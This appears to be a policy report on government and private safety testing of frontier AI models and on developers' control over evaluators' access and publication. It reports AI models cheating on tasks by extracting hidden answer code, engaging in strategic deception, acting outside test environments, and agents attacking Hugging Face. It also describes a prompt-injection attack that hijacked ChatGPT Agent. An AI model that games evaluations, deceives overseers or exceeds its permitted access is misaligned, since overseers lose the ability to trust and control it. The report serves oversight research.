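Most of these writers are more concerned with using frontier models than with testing them early. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that debates about AI sovereignty have focused mainly on dependence on foreign technology and much less on dangers such as cyberattacks and rogue agents. A coalition that won a concession from Washington might therefore use it to secure a reliable supply of models for its companies, and its safety institutes would still have to ask for early access.

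## What does safety research lose when foreign institutes are shut out?

American models themselves might be almost as safe as they are now if only American bodies could test them before release. The US centre would still examine them, and developers would still publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards and usually come out at launch. Private evaluators would keep working with the developers, and foreign institutes could test each model once it was on sale.

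Private evaluators have become a serious alternative to government testers. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who train or use it. Its *Scheming research* lists 12 assessments of OpenAI releases between August 2024 and July 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September 2026, the day the model launched. METR, an American non-profit, was working with Anthropic on a model that British government testers may not have had access to, given the White House's reported request that month.

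Outside testers can be a diverse group even without foreign governments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it worked with many external testers.

Using fewer testers would also reduce the chance of an accident. When a model's safeguards are lowered for a test, a mistake in the set-up can let it act outside the test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. UK AISI had to change its procedures after similar incidents.

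### The US centre in late 2026

The US centre had no permanent head in November 2026, according to AP. Collin Burns lost the job in April, his replacement stayed only a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget was still only $10 million a year, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

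Some critics told AP that the centre's informal reporting to the White House could lead officials to alter or soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and funding. The article gives no example of an altered finding.

The centre may still be doing a lot of testing in private, and users in every country benefit if it finds a flaw and the developer fixes it. But when it publishes nothing, a Canadian minister has to ask Washington or rely on the developer to find out how dangerous a model is.

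The centre's mandate also affects what it looks for. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists its tasks, which focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model's tendency to deceive its developer is harder to demonstrate, so it may get less attention. The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That could make it reluctant to publish a finding that a foreign regulator might use, though there is no evidence that it has withheld one for this reason.

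Relying on one government tester is riskier because there is no agreed way to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that there is still no standard process even for an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a major mistake along the way. Without settled methods, a second team is more likely to notice something the first wasn't looking for.

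### System cards and tests after release

The developer decides what goes into a system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it reports outside testers' findings, including those of the American and British institutes, "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. A system card also can't include an outside assessment if the tester doesn't give one. Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment, and Apollo's list of assessments doesn't include a reason.

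Testing after release can work well for some flaws. In July 2025 the US centre attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws in the released product and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent through misleading text. The attack worked about half the time and could let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* relays that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

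But the centre had received early access to the agent, which helped it understand how the system worked before it attacked the finished version. A foreign institute that first saw the product at launch would have started later. Flaws in a model's behaviour may also take longer to fix than ordinary software bugs, because the developer may need to retrain the model.

### The evaluators inside OpenAI

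On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work with its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four will examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developer intended. The table lists the main terms that OpenAI and the assessors have made public.

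| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions |
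| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, to an extent that OpenAI has not spelled out | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

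Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff were due to start six weeks at the company in early December. OpenAI must approve each of them and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work itself. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about that model. However, Transluce can say which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

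Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the pilot's publication rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

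These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that they may speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

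Even so, the assessors will see records of a model's training, which a tester with only a finished model can't reconstruct. No foreign institute is publicly known to have had both training records and on-site work. Researchers could therefore learn more about scheming from this arrangement than from a British test.

Private assessment would replace the work of government institutes less well in testing for dangerous knowledge. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, not on how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses other private testers for that, but they may lack secret information that a government tester can consult. The assessors also work for themselves and the public, so a foreign government would get only the findings they publish.

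An American restriction might also affect private evaluators. As worded, the June export order would have required foreign members of any of these four teams to have a licence to use the restricted models.

### What has British testing added?

The best published example is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI let the institute use its safeguard prototypes and the models that monitored other models' reasoning, and the two sides met weekly. The institute produced more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, according to OpenAI's account in TMCnet. OpenAI responded with changes to its engineering and policy enforcement, and with some retraining.

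GPT-5 came out on 7 August, so at least some of this work preceded its launch. The institute could not have tested the prototypes as an ordinary customer. An American team with the same access might have found the same weaknesses, but that summer the US centre was working on the security of OpenAI's agents. The two institutes were covering different risks, and losing one would have left the other with more work.

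Britain's contribution is harder to establish in Anthropic's case. Government testers found the jailbreak that made the company rebuild its safeguards, but CyberScoop attributes the finding to joint work with the American and British institutes and doesn't say which team discovered it. If the Americans did, Anthropic could have learned of the flaw without foreign help.

British tests have also given outsiders independent measurements of models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which most governments and researchers couldn't try. The results helped network defenders judge what they would soon face, though they didn't by themselves make the models safer.

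Most accounts of fixed flaws come from the companies and the institutes, which both benefit from describing their cooperation as a success. None of these accounts describes the British institute rejecting a developer's conclusion that a model was safe enough to release. The developers may have been right each time, or the institute may have disagreed privately.

### How can dependence affect the research?

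A developer can influence what an institute studies and publishes even if the institute keeps its access. The clearest evidence comes from contracts with private evaluators. According to the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors need written approval before they publish, and must keep confidential both the terms of the agreement and anything they produce by testing an unreleased model. OpenAI offers to pay assessors but says payment never depends on the results. It is unclear whether UK AISI accepts similar limits on publication.

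After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

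Some control is reasonable, because a published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes it, and a developer that couldn't protect its trade secrets would share less. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

A small bias in which reports developers approve for publication could mislead readers, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose, hypothetically, that evaluators carry out 20 assessments and find a serious problem in 10. If developers approve nine of the 10 favourable reports and six of the 10 unfavourable ones, six of the 15 published reports, or 40 per cent, will describe a serious problem, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Nobody has published the data needed to measure any such bias.

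Time is another limit. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site, which makes at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

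Evaluators may also need more time because models are getting harder to measure. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A team with a few days can report such a problem but will struggle to design new tasks that prevent the cheating.

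The developer also has a large say in which questions evaluators can answer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative. In practice, this lets the company decide what would be informative. OpenAI acknowledged in November that METR's first assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

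A publicly funded institute has more freedom to choose its research questions. UK AISI built its Zero Energy test without needing a developer to commission it. The institute needed OpenAI's permission only to run the test on an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off.

The suspicion that evaluators avoid criticising firms that could drop them is harder to check. AP notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Three former OpenAI safety employees argued that the November terms would make it easy to hide problems. They know the company well, but they have a grievance against it because it fired them. thezvi adds that OpenAI had apparently fired them over how they shared information during an outside safety collaboration, which might make other staff more careful about what they tell assessors.

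The published record gives some evidence against the suspicion that evaluators soften their reports to protect their access. In May 2025 Apollo Research reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied, and four months later Anthropic let Apollo assess Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, and OpenAI gave METR deeper access in November. Criticism evidently doesn't always end an evaluator's access. But an evaluator who softened a report would be unlikely to say so, and these examples can't show how often evaluators do it.

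### Does trust give testers more than a law could?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defends voluntary testing on the grounds that it produces deep access. It says its work benefited from non-public tools and details of safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI shared. It doesn't compare this with what a law could have obtained, but supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that a company forced to cooperate may answer only what the regulator asks, while one that trusts the testers may also explain which safeguard worries its engineers or help the testers interpret a strange result.

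METR similarly argues for trying out evaluation methods in its own work without the "additional friction" of a formal oversight relationship. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what this can achieve.

Although no law required them to, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

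Nobody has yet seen what compelled access produces, so any comparison with voluntary access is one-sided. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to request more than OpenAI has given its embedded assessors. But until the office completes an evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether a reluctant company would hand over useful material or only the minimum.

Access based on trust also depends on the developer feeling free to grant it. Britain had spent about two years building good relations with Anthropic when the company launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. A legal duty might have made talks with Anthropic's engineers less frank, but it would have given the company a reason to hold them.

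The depth of access may soon matter more than it did in 2025. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, and took some comfort from that. If a later model misbehaves less, testers will need to know whether it has improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says that traditional testing before release can't settle this, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A foreign institute that regained only its former early access still couldn't tell which had happened.
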